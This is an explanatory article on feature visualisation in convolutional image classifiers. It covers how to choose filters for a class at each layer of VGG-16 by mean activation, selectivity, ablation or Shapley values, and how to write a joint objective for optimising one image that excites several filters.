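# Combining many filters into one image to show how a convolutional network builds a class concept, layer by layer

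## What a combined-filter image is

A combined-filter image, or combined image for short, is a synthetic picture that strongly activates several chosen filters in one layer of an image classifier at the same time. To see what a classifier has learned about a class such as "Egyptian cat", a researcher can pick the filters that matter most for that class at each layer, make one picture per layer, and arrange the pictures in order from the network's input to its output. The sequence is meant to show how the network builds up its concept of the class. The method belongs to feature visualisation, a branch of interpretability research that studies neural networks by generating inputs that their parts respond to.

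### Filters, feature maps and logits

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which take in a photograph as grids of numbers, one per colour, and pass it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new grids from the previous ones. The running example is VGG-16, which Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman published in 2014 and which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes its input as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and its structure as thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The convolutional layers fall into five groups. Each layer in the first group has 64 filters, and the number per layer doubles from group to group until it reaches 512, for a total of 4,224 filters.

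A filter is a small block of learned weights that acts as a detector for one kind of pattern. In VGG-16 it spans three by three positions and reaches through every grid that the previous layer produced, so a filter in the second layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The network slides the filter across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. In symbols, the response of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is

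$$a_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\, z_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the $c$-th input grid, $w_k$ holds the weights, $b_k$ is the constant, and $u$ and $v$ run over −1, 0 and 1. The grid of all these responses is the filter's feature map. Many authors write "channel" or "unit" where this text has "filter", and some write "neuron", though others keep that word for a single position in the map.

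After each group of layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest number in every two-by-two block, which halves the width and height of the maps. A feature map has 224 by 224 entries in the first group but only 14 by 14 in the last. Each entry in a later map depends on a larger patch of the photograph, called its receptive field. According to Yu and colleagues, this patch is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 92 at the end of the fourth group and 196 in the last convolutional layer, close to the full width of the image.

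The fully connected layers turn the last feature maps into 1,000 raw scores, called class logits, one per class. A final function, the softmax, converts these logits into probabilities that add up to one.

### Activation maximisation

Training a network means changing its weights to suit a fixed set of images. Activation maximisation reverses the roles: the weights stay frozen and the image changes. Let $A_k(x)$ be the average of filter $k$'s feature map when the input is the image $x$. The procedure starts from random noise, runs it through the network as far as the filter's layer, and works out by backpropagation (the chain-rule calculation that also serves in training) how $A_k$ would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Then every pixel moves a small step in the direction that raises $A_k$:

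$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial A_k(x)}{\partial x},$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. This is gradient ascent on the image, and after enough repetitions it yields a single-filter image. A tutorial for the Keras programming library, fchollet's *Visualizing what convnets learn* (2020), takes thirty steps from an almost grey picture; Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, take 1,000. The problem has many local peaks and gradient ascent climbs only one of them, so a different noise image can lead to a different picture.

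Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that the bare update produces an image full of fine-grained noise. The network responds strongly to this image, but a person can make out very little in it. Practitioners therefore add a regulariser, meaning any constraint or prior that steers the image towards looking natural.

The same update can raise a class logit instead of a filter's response. Most work uses the logit rather than the probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall, so an image that maximises it may contain little of the class itself. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) maximised the scores for "black swan", "goose", "tree frog" and "cheeseburger" in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, and could easily identify several parts or copies of the object in each picture. But a class-logit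 image is a single picture for the whole network, so it does not show at what depth a beak or a bun first appears.

### Why combine filters

Seeing how the network builds a class concept across its layers requires looking at its filters, but a full set of single-filter images for VGG-16 would contain 4,224 pictures, too many to be practical. Most would have no particular bearing on cats, and those that do would look the same for any other class, because a single-filter image depends only on the filter.

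Single filters are also too small a unit to look at, because one object excites many of them. Yu and colleagues listed the filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer that responded most to patches of car photographs. Three responded to car windows, and others to the bonnet and the wheels. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* reports a count of dog filters from Network Dissection, a method that compares the places where a filter responds most strongly with human labels for every pixel. With a rather loose threshold for a match, VGG trained on ImageNet had 95 dog filters, 91 of them in the last convolutional layer, more than a sixth of the 512 there. A grid of 91 dog-like pictures shows that the layer has many such detectors, but not what kind of image would excite them all at once.

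Pasting single-filter images together does not produce a combined-filter image. The network is non-linear, so the average of two images that each excite one filter may excite neither. Olah and colleagues instead optimised a single image to excite two filters together, one for black-and-white images and one for mosaics, and got a black-and-white mosaic. Mahendran and Vedaldi had earlier noted, about their own single-filter images, that activations may need to be combined to be meaningful.

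### From single units to whole layers and back

The idea of searching for the input that most strongly activates a unit is older than deep learning. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces it to the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from neurons in its visual cortex. The work on artificial networks starts with a 2009 technical report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal, who used gradient ascent to find an image that maximises a single unit's response. In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues applied the method to a "cat" unit in a network trained without labels. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the class scores of a classifier in 2013.

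DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev and others at Google released in 2015, went to the opposite extreme by optimizing for an entire layer. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) gives DeepDream's objective as the layer's squared activation, with no term for a class. Squaring favours activations that are already strong, so faint resemblances in the starting photograph become vivid.

The vocabulary for describing combinations of filters comes from a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues. They treated the responses of a layer as coordinates in a space, so any weighted mix of filters is a direction in that space and has its own image. They wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and that a real network has hundreds of directions interacting.

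Later work mostly used a photograph to select the filters. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* starts from an activation vector, the list of how strongly every filter in a layer responded to one patch of an image, and optimises a picture from it. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) uses the strongest responses to a given photograph as its target and matches them across several layers together. A combined image for a class needs a set of filters that applies to the whole class and comes from one layer.

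### The procedure in five steps

1. Choose the filters. At one layer, score every filter for its importance to the class and keep the top few. These form the target set $S$. The score may be a correlation, a gradient or the effect of removing the filter, and the choice affects everything that follows.
2. Write the joint objective, a formula that turns the responses of the target set into one number. The simplest is a plain sum, $J(x) = \sum_{k \in S} A_k(x)$, though a sum lets one loud filter drown out the rest.
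3. Optimise. Put $J$ in place of $A_k$ in the update above and run gradient ascent from noise, with a regulariser.
4. Repeat at every layer of interest, with the same settings, so that differences between the pictures come from the layers.
5. Test the result, for instance against control images made in the same way from filters that should carry no information about the class.

No published paper appears to carry out all five steps for a class at every layer. Two come close, from different sides.

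Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021) did the layer-by-layer part in *PCACE*. They fed 300 photographs of a class through VGG-16 and ranked the filters in each convolutional layer by how closely their feature maps tracked the class logit, allowing for non-linear relationships. For "Egyptian cat", they showed the top five filters at all thirteen layers, but they visualized each filter separately, which produced 65 single-filter images rather than thirteen combined ones.

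*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) describes TEXTER, a system that combines features in one image. It finds the six features that contribute most to a classifier's prediction, adds up their activations and optimises an image to raise the sum. In a ResNet, a later family of convolutional networks, each of these features is the average of one feature map in the last convolutional layer, so the result is a combined-filter image. The experiments cover only that final layer, and TEXTER selects the six features for one photograph at a time, whereas the five-step procedure needs a set for the whole class.

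A typical sequence therefore has to be inferred from related results. For the lower and middle layers, the evidence concerns single filters. Zhu and Cangelosi describe edges, gradients and fine stripes in the first few layers of MobileNet, a small convolutional network; honeycombs, grids and spirals in the middle; and fur, eyes and flower-like or face-like shapes near the top. The grid that Casacuberta and colleagues made for the cat class also grows more complex with depth. Combined images for a cat should change in the same way, from a fine texture not specific to cats, through something like fur, to eyes and ears. These parts will probably appear repeatedly and in no anatomical order, because the objective rewards a response anywhere in the feature map. Some late images may also be unreadable, since Network Dissection found no matching human concept for 193 of the 512 filters in VGG's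 last convolutional layer.

### Three claims that a sequence may support

If the late pictures show ears and whiskers, a reader might draw any of three conclusions. The first is that the image looks like the class. The second is that the chosen filters carry information about the class, so their responses help distinguish photographs of cats from other photographs. The third is that the network uses this information to recognise cats, so its cat logit would change if the filters were turned off. It is easy to move from the first conclusion to the third without noticing, but evidence for one does not settle the others.

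Casacuberta and colleagues ranked filters by how well their responses tracked the class logit. Most of the top filters responded to the animal's surroundings or to the edges of shapes, not to the animal itself. In the first layer of a ResNet-18, a filter that consistently picked out the cat came last, while one that responded to whatever lay next to the cat came second. The mismatch was even clearer with handwritten digits, where most of the top-ranked filters hardly responded to a synthetic image that maximised a digit's logit. Such a correlation doesn't prove that the network uses a filter either, but these results show that a target set can have a strong statistical tie to the class and still produce a picture with no cat in it.

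Resemblance also depends on who is judging. Yamauchi and colleagues made combined images starting from 1,000 test photographs in 200 classes, then gave them back to the classifier. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each assigned 92% of the images to the originally predicted class, and on average both were more confident than they had been about the photographs. This success is partly built in, because a ResNet turns its final features into logits with a single linear layer, so an image that raises the six largest contributions will tend to raise the logit too. That doesn't fully explain the result, since the same method recovered the predicted class only 11% of the time on a vision transformer, which lacks the convolutional structure. Classifiers also respond readily to patterns that people cannot read, so these results don't show whether a person would recognize the class in the images.

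Use is the hardest of the three to get from a picture, because the optimisation involves only the layers up to the target set. If that set is in the seventh layer, the image runs through seven layers and the gradient comes back through the same seven. The remaining layers, which determine what becomes of those responses, play no part. The picture can therefore reflect use only through the way the filters were chosen. At the very end of a ResNet that can be enough, because a feature's contribution to the logit is its activation times a weight, and switching the feature off lowers the logit by exactly that amount. In earlier layers, many non-linear steps lie between a filter and the logit, and other filters may duplicate its work, so one has to switch filters off and measure what happens.

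## Choosing which filters to combine for a class

Switching filters off and measuring how much worse the network recognizes a class is the most direct way to find which filters the class depends on. This is slow, so many rankings use faster methods. They all start from a trained network, one of its layers and a set of photographs of the class, and give each filter a single score. In the formulas below, $X_c$ is the set of photographs of class $c$, $y_c(x)$ is the class logit on image $x$, and $A_k(x)$, as before, is the average of filter $k$'s feature map.

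### Scores from the responses alone

The simplest score is a filter's mean activation on the class:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} A_k(x).$$

Ranking filters by their mean activation on photographs of the class requires one forward pass per photograph and no images of other classes. But a filter that responds strongly to everything ranks high for every class. The score also depends on an arbitrary scale. If you double the weights and bias of one filter in VGG-16 and halve the next layer's weights on its output, the filter's mean activation doubles but the network computes the same function.

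Class selectivity avoids both problems by comparing the class with everything else. If $a$ is the filter's mean response to photographs of the class and $b$ its mean response to photographs of all other classes, the score is

$$s_k = \frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

The score is 1 for a filter that responds only to the class, 0 for one that responds equally to the class and to other classes, and negative for one that responds more strongly to other classes.

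Selective filters can matter to particular classes even when removing them barely changes overall accuracy. Ari Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that a filter's selectivity was a poor guide to its contribution to overall accuracy, and warned that studying highly selective units could mislead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early design with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing more selective filters did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos had found, but more damage to the worst-affected class. Removing a filter for beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 on "bedroom".

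So selectivity does provide loose evidence about single classes. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a filter's selectivity for every class, which class would lose the most accuracy if the filter were removed. It was right 38% of the time, far better than guessing among 365 classes. But selectivity ignores how strongly a filter responds. A filter that averages 0.02 on cats and 0.001 on other classes scores 0.90, although it barely responds to either.

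A third option is to train a linear classifier on the responses and use its weights as scores:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta + \sum_k w_k A_k(x)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training finds the weights $w_k$ and the constant $\beta$. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this for visual concepts such as "dog" and "wheel", and the same method works for class labels. Unlike the other two scores, the weights take account of the other filters in the layer: one that merely repeats its neighbour adds nothing and may end up with a weight near zero. Which of the two duplicates keeps the weight can be a matter of chance, however, and a loud filter needs a smaller weight than a quiet one, so the responses should be on a common scale before training. Fong and Vedaldi ranked filters by the absolute size of the weight. That makes sense for recognition,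 where a filter that signals "no dog here" is useful, but a target set should contain only filters with positive weights, because the image is supposed to excite them.

None of these scores involves the layers above the filter, so none can establish that the network uses what the filter detects.

### Scores that involve the rest of the network

The cheapest way to bring in the later layers is to multiply each response by the gradient of the class logit:

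$$g_k = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c}\sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)\,\frac{\partial y_c(x)}{\partial a_k(i,j)}.$$

Each product is a linear estimate of how much the logit would fall if that response dropped to zero. One backward pass per photograph scores every filter in every layer. The estimate is exact when only linear steps separate the filter from the logit, as at the end of a ResNet. In earlier layers, it can be badly wrong. Suppose a later layer computes $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ and both responses equal 1. A small change to either response doesn't change the result, so both gradients are zero and both filters score zero, although removing both would reduce the result from 1 to 0.

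Ablation measures a filter's contribution to a class instead of estimating it. The experimenter sets the filter's output to zero, runs the photographs through the network again without retraining it, and records how much accuracy on the class drops. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* for the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that classifies the same 365 kinds of places. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell it from all the others, a test on which guessing scores 50%.

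For "ski resort", the four filters whose removal hurt most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues then removed whole sets of filters, having ranked them on the training photographs and keeping separate photographs for the test:

| Filters removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
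|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty of the 512 filters were thus almost enough to recognise a ski resort, and without them the network could barely do it. Across the 365 classes, removing a class's top twenty filters lowered accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues did not make combined images, but a picture that strongly activated all four of the top ski-resort filters would presumably contain snow, mountains, houses and trees, which together suggest a ski resort though none does alone.

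Ablation scores can also be negative. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes removing 10% or 25% of the filters from each convolutional layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. Accuracy fell on average, but it rose for some classes. Ranking filters by the absolute size of their effect would therefore mix filters that support a class with filters that work against it, and a combined image for "cat" would include some of the evidence against a cat.

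The value that replaces a removed filter's output also affects how important the filter appears. A filter that responds in much the same way to every image acts as a constant, and the next layer's weights have adapted to it. Setting its output to zero disrupts the next layer for all classes, which makes the filter look important. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) avoids this by fixing a removed filter's output at its average over a set of validation images, so that later layers lose the filter's information but still receive the usual level of signal.

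Their main concern is a different weakness, which ablation one filter at a time shares with the gradient. If two filters do the same job, removing either leaves the other in place and both appear useless. Ghorbani and Zou borrow a solution from game theory, the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ filters and $V(T)$ the network's performance when only the filters in $T$ are working. The value of filter $k$ is

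$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{V(T \cup \{k\}) - V(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}},$$

the average gain from adding the filter, taken over all sizes of group and all groups of each size. Take a toy network of two interchangeable filters, with performance 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. Ablation gives each a score of $1 - 1 = 0$. The Shapley formula averages a gain of 1 (when the filter joins an empty network) with a gain of 0 (when its twin is already there) and gives each filter ½.

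The sum runs over every possible group of filters, so computing it exactly is infeasible for a real network. Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters. They estimated the values by removing filters in random order and recording the loss after each removal. To make this practical, they stopped following an order once the network's performance had collapsed, and they kept sampling only the filters they couldn't yet place inside or outside the top group. Even so, most filters in a much smaller network took thousands of samples each.

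For a single class, they defined $V$ as the share of its photographs that the network labelled correctly, and first set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top ten filters for "carousel" left 20% accuracy on that class, and removing the top twenty left 8%. With neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, the figures were 64% and 40%, so the Shapley ranking was clearly better at finding the filters that matter for the class. The critical filters for "zebra" included one for diagonal stripes. Those for "dumbbell" included one for dumbbell shapes and one for people with visible arms. The network relies on arms to recognise dumbbells, so an arm in a combined image for "dumbbell" would not mean the filters were badly chosen.

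These values rank filters across the whole network, but a layer-by-layer sequence needs the highest-ranking filters within each layer. In some layers, even those filters may contribute very little to the class.

### A worked example with four filters

Changing the criterion can completely change the target set, even for the same class and layer. The numbers in this table are invented, and the selectivity column is calculated from the two columns before it.

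| Filter | Mean response in the class | Mean response elsewhere | Selectivity | Loss of class accuracy when ablated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| D | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.2 |

If the target set holds two filters, ranking by mean activation gives A and D, ranking by selectivity gives C and B, and ranking by ablation gives C and D. The first two sets have no filter in common. Even a small change to the selectivity formula can change the set. Using the plain difference $a - b$ would give B and D, which both score 2.5, while C scores 1.8.

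Filter A responds strongly to images of every class, perhaps because it detects a common texture, and that texture could dominate the combined image. Filter B is highly selective, yet removing it barely affects the network's output. Later layers may ignore it, or another filter may compensate for its absence, and only a Shapley value or a joint ablation could tell which. Filter D shows why selectivity should not be the only test. It responds to many images of other classes, as a fur detector would in a network that also recognizes dogs and bears, but removing it makes the network worse at recognizing the class.

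Ablation or Shapley values are the better basis for choosing filters if the sequence is meant to show what the network uses, provided the sign of each score is kept. Selectivity suits the weaker claim that the filters carry information about the class. Mean activation alone supports neither claim. A practical compromise is to shortlist perhaps fifty filters per layer by gradient times activation and ablate only those, although the shortlist can miss filters that substitute for each other.

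### How many filters to take

Combining the same number of filters from every layer of VGG-16 covers a larger share of the early layers than of the late ones. Ten filters are 16% of a 64-filter layer but 2% of a 512-filter layer. Combining the same share of each layer makes the number of filters vary instead. Two per cent of 64 is about one filter, while 16% of 512 is about 82, which means optimising one image for far more filters at once. Either way, some of the change from image to image will come from the number or share of filters chosen.

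Alternatively, a measurement can determine how many filters to combine. In the ski-resort experiment, the network's accuracy was 31.4 points above guessing. Removing four filters took away 17.4 of those points (55%), and removing twenty took away 27.9 (89%). One could choose such a percentage in advance and add filters at each layer until removing them together reaches it. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they removed filters from AlexNet's last convolutional layer one after another, choosing at each step the filter whose removal hurt the class most. Removing five filters lowered class accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing filters at random made a negligible difference. Because each step takes account of the filters already gone, this procedure can also catch a stand-in once the filter it duplicates has been removed.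 *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule that requires less computation. It takes the smallest set of units that accounts for a chosen fraction of the attribution, calculated as gradient times activation.

The right number of filters to combine also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in the last convolutional layer, which switches off a random half of the filters at each training step. This spread class information across the filters, and no single filter mattered much to any class. The same ten filters would then cover less of the network's information about a class.

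Fong and Vedaldi approached the question from the side of information, asking how many filters it takes to represent a concept. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and a collection of more than 60,000 photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and materials to objects and whole scenes. For each concept they learned weights over all the filters in a layer and compared the result with the best single filter. One task was to decide whether the concept was present in an image (classification), the other to mark the region that it occupied (segmentation). The table gives the share of concepts for which the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single filter:

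| AlexNet layer | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| 4 | 87.9% | 82.3% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 75.7% |

Combinations often beat single filters by a wide margin, up to a factor of four even for simple concepts such as colours. In the last layers of several other networks, the improvement was two- to fourfold for those trained with labels and five- to sixfold for those trained without. These factors must refer to segmentation, since accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no test can at most double. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures mainly to concepts with very few training photographs and to objects that cover less than 1% of the image, so the decline in the segmentation column may not mean that single filters become good enough with depth.

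The number of filters needed was tested by keeping only those with the largest weights in layer 5 and relearning the weights. Segmentation worked best with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed about 15 for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories. A target set of ten or twenty of the layer's 256 filters is therefore about right for segmenting an object, but too small to capture all the layer's information about whether the object is present.

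These results are the best evidence that a group of filters is a better unit of study than a single filter. But they apply to weighted groups, and a target set has no weights unless the joint objective includes them.

### Overlap between classes

In the early layers, the target sets for different classes must share many filters. With 1,000 classes and ten filters per class, the average filter in a 64-filter layer belongs to the sets of 156 classes. In a 512-filter layer, the average is 20. The kind of feature that early filters detect increases the overlap further. A first-layer filter in VGG-16 receives a patch three pixels wide, and any photograph contains edges and patches of colour at that scale. The filter's average response to cats is therefore close to its average response to buses, and differences between classes depend on things such as how much green there is in the background.

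No one seems to have measured this overlap layer by layer, but two sets of results suggest that it is greater in early layers. Ghorbani and Zou found that the filters most important for Inception-v3's overall accuracy tended to be in early layers, while filters critical for one class were more common in deeper layers. Fong and Vedaldi found that about 15% of the filters in AlexNet's first layer were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts in the segmentation task.

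A simple measure for two target sets $S$ and $S'$ is the Jaccard index, the number of shared filters divided by the number of filters in either set:

$$J(S, S') = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}.$$

If two sets of ten filters share six, $J = 6/14 = 0.43$. How far this exceeds chance depends on the size of the layer. Two random sets of ten share $10 \times 10 / 64 = 1.6$ filters on average in a layer of 64, but only 0.2 in a layer of 512. Six shared filters are about four times the chance level in the small layer and thirty times in the large one, so comparisons between layers should also report the chance level.

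An upper limit on the overlap can also be measured by splitting the cat photographs into two halves, ranking the filters separately on each half, and comparing the two sets. If the two cat sets overlap no more than a cat set and a bus set do, the ranking at that layer contains no usable information about the class, and any difference between the cat picture and the bus picture is noise. This test takes almost no compute and should come before any optimisation.

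The Jaccard index also depends on the cut-off, since it ignores the filter in eleventh place. Comparing the complete lists of scores avoids that. Fong and Vedaldi compared their weight vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In layer 5 of AlexNet, with the segmentation weights, the cosine was 0.81 between "dog" and "cat" and 0.73 between "dog" and "horse". So related classes rely on much the same filters even late in a network, and a combined image for "Egyptian cat" may be hard to tell from one for "tabby".

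If the sequence is to show how the network builds up a class, it should include the filters that classes share. The network processes cats and buses with the same early filters, so the first pictures for different classes should be nearly identical. Subtracting each filter's average score over all classes, or leaving out the general-purpose filters as Ghorbani and Zou did, would make the early pictures differ more between classes, but would give a false impression of the network.

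### Filters that respond to several things

All of these rankings treat a filter as a detector for one thing, but many filters are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with no evident connection. Bağcı and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. A usual explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than a layer has filters, so some filters represent more than one.

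A filter that responds to more than one pattern can belong in a target set and still spoil the image. Suppose a filter responds to both cats' ears and car bonnets. In photographs of cats, only the ears activate it, so selectivity and ablation correctly rank it high for "cat". But the optimisation starts from noise, which favours neither pattern, and gradient ascent follows whichever one raises the response more easily. The finished image may then contain part of a car, even though the network did not use car features to recognise the cats.

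The other filters in the target set give some protection against one filter's second meaning. If the other nine respond to parts of cats, drawing an ear may raise several responses at once, while a bonnet raises only one. The protection is incomplete because the objective averages over the whole feature map, so a bonnet can appear in a corner without disturbing the ears in the middle. If two or three filters in the set share the same second meaning, they will also reinforce each other.

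Other filters respond to several forms, or facets, of one concept. Fong and Vedaldi show a filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Class logits also respond to multiple facets. The "bell pepper" logit has to respond to red, yellow and green peppers, whole or sliced, so an image that maximises it can mix all of these and resemble no actual pepper.

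### Separating facets and meanings

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) introduced the first systematic method for visualising the facets of a class. They took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and recorded the 4,096 activations each one produced in a late fully connected layer. They reduced these activations to a point in two dimensions for each photograph, grouped the points into ten clusters, and averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre. They then started activation maximisation from each of these blurred averages instead of from noise.

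For "bell pepper", this produced separate images of a single red pepper, a group of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. "Grocery store" yielded rows of fruit in some images and a shop front in another. For two of the grocery-store images, the network ranked "grocery store" second, behind "custard apple" in one and "fig" in the other. Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to hidden units and concluded that units in higher layers have more facets than those in lower ones.

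The evidence consists of pictures, and part of what appears in them comes from the starting image. An optimisation that begins with a reddish blur made from photographs of red peppers already has some of the pepper's colour. For combined images, it may be safer to use the clusters earlier, when choosing the filters. This would mean sorting the cat photographs into groups such as faces and whole bodies, ranking the filters separately for each group, and optimising an image for each set of filters, starting from noise.

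DUNE, by Bağcı and colleagues, splits a polysemantic filter into subunits. Clustering the photographs of a class does not help with such a filter, because its second meaning never appears in them. DUNE collects the image patches that excite the filter most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each response by multiplying the incoming value by its weight. Patches with different meanings should have different contributors, so DUNE clusters the patches by these contributions and creates one subunit per cluster. A weight that clearly belongs to one cluster goes to that cluster's subunit, and the subunits share the other weights equally.

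Suppose the ear-and-bonnet filter has weights of 2 on a fur detector, 2 on a shiny-metal detector and 1 on an edge detector. DUNE might split it into an ear subunit with weights (2, 0, ½) and a bonnet subunit with weights (0, 2, ½). If the detectors output 3, 0 and 1 for a patch of cat, the subunits give 6.5 and 0.5. These add up to 7, which is what the original filter computes before negative values become zero. The split therefore leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, and the cat's target set can include the ear subunit without the bonnet subunit.

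Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on the final layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activate it most and measured how similar the model's representations of those images were. Average similarity rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.3%. When three AI models judged which units had the more coherent images, DUNE ranked second among twelve methods, behind an older matrix factorisation that lowered the model's accuracy by six points.

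The method cannot yet be applied to the convolutional filters in the running example, VGG-16, because they are 3×3 and the method covers only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions. Bağcı and colleagues mention a 2025 predecessor that can split ordinary convolutional filters, but it needs labelled concepts and leaves a residual unit that can't be interpreted. Needing labels is less of a problem here than in most applications, since the procedure already starts from labelled photographs.

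A more common approach uses learned features instead of individual filters as the unit. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a mixture of features, with only a few active for any one image. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained one on the last pooled layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. Each number in this layer is the average of one feature map, and the autoencoder is linear, so each of its features is a weighted sum of filters. An image that maximises one feature therefore combines filters, using weights from training rather than from a ranking. For the feature most active on golf balls, the optimisation went from noise to circular shapes and then to objects with a golf ball's dimpled surface.

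An autoencoder can lower the model's accuracy because it reproduces the activations only approximately. In the tests of Bağcı and colleagues, the autoencoder with the most coherent features lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%. With some types, the features can also change when training starts from different random values. The average similarity between runs was 13% for the plainest type and 87% for the most stable one, compared with 92% for DUNE's subunits. A layer-by-layer sequence would need a separate autoencoder for every layer, but Flovik trained one only at the end of the network. Flovik also found that sharing between classes increased when the number of classes rose from ten to 100.

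The features also need to be ranked, but a feature can be highly active on a class without being needed to recognize it. Flovik ranks features by the size of their mean activation on the class, then tests them by weakening the final-layer weights that depend on a feature. Weakening the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes, so in that case the ranking had found a feature that the network uses. A feature for towers was often active on both churches and petrol pumps, but weakening it reduced accuracy only on the pumps. Flovik suggests that the network can still recognize churches by their steeples and stained glass. A target set chosen by mean activation could include the tower feature for both classes, and the church picture would then show a tower even though the network can recognize churches without that feature.

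## Writing one objective for many filters

Two joint objectives applied to the same target set can lead to pictures with little in common.

In an invented example, a layer has two target filters. Filter A's average response can reach 50, while filter B's never exceeds 5. Only three images are possible. Their responses (A, B) are (50, 0) for the first, (0, 5) for the second, and (30, 3) for the third, which is 60% of each filter's maximum. Only the third image shows the filters combined, but several common objectives score another image higher. The highest score in each row is in bold.

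| Objective | (50, 0) | (0, 5) | (30, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | **50** | 5 | 33 |
| Sum, each filter divided by its maximum | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.2** |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | **3** |
| Minimum, each filter divided by its maximum | 0 | 0 | **0.6** |
| Sum of squares | **2,500** | 25 | 909 |
| Sum of squares, each filter divided by its maximum | **1.0** | **1.0** | 0.72 |

### Plain and weighted sums

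The plain sum is higher for the image that excites A alone, even if B matters far more to the class. The gradient has the same bias, because a change to the image that raises each filter's activation by a tenth of its maximum adds 5 to the sum through A and only 0.5 through B.

*Feature Visualization I*, a web tutorial separate from Olah's article of almost the same name, applies the plain sum to two features from neighbouring layers of InceptionV3. In the resulting picture, animal eyes from one feature appear in some areas and are missing from others. The tutorial also tries computing the two gradients separately and then adding them, in the hope that both features would rise. This made almost no difference because the gradient of a sum is already the sum of the gradients. Scaling the two gradients to the same length before adding them would make a difference.

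A weighted sum gives each filter its own coefficient:

$$J_w(x) = \sum_{k \in S} w_k\,A_k(x).$$

The weights define a direction in activation space. They can come from the ranking that selected the filters, for instance the loss of accuracy after ablation. Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised a weighted sum of this kind for HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in an image. A HOG detector for bicycles is a long list of positive and negative weights, and the image that maximised the sum had recognisable wheels.

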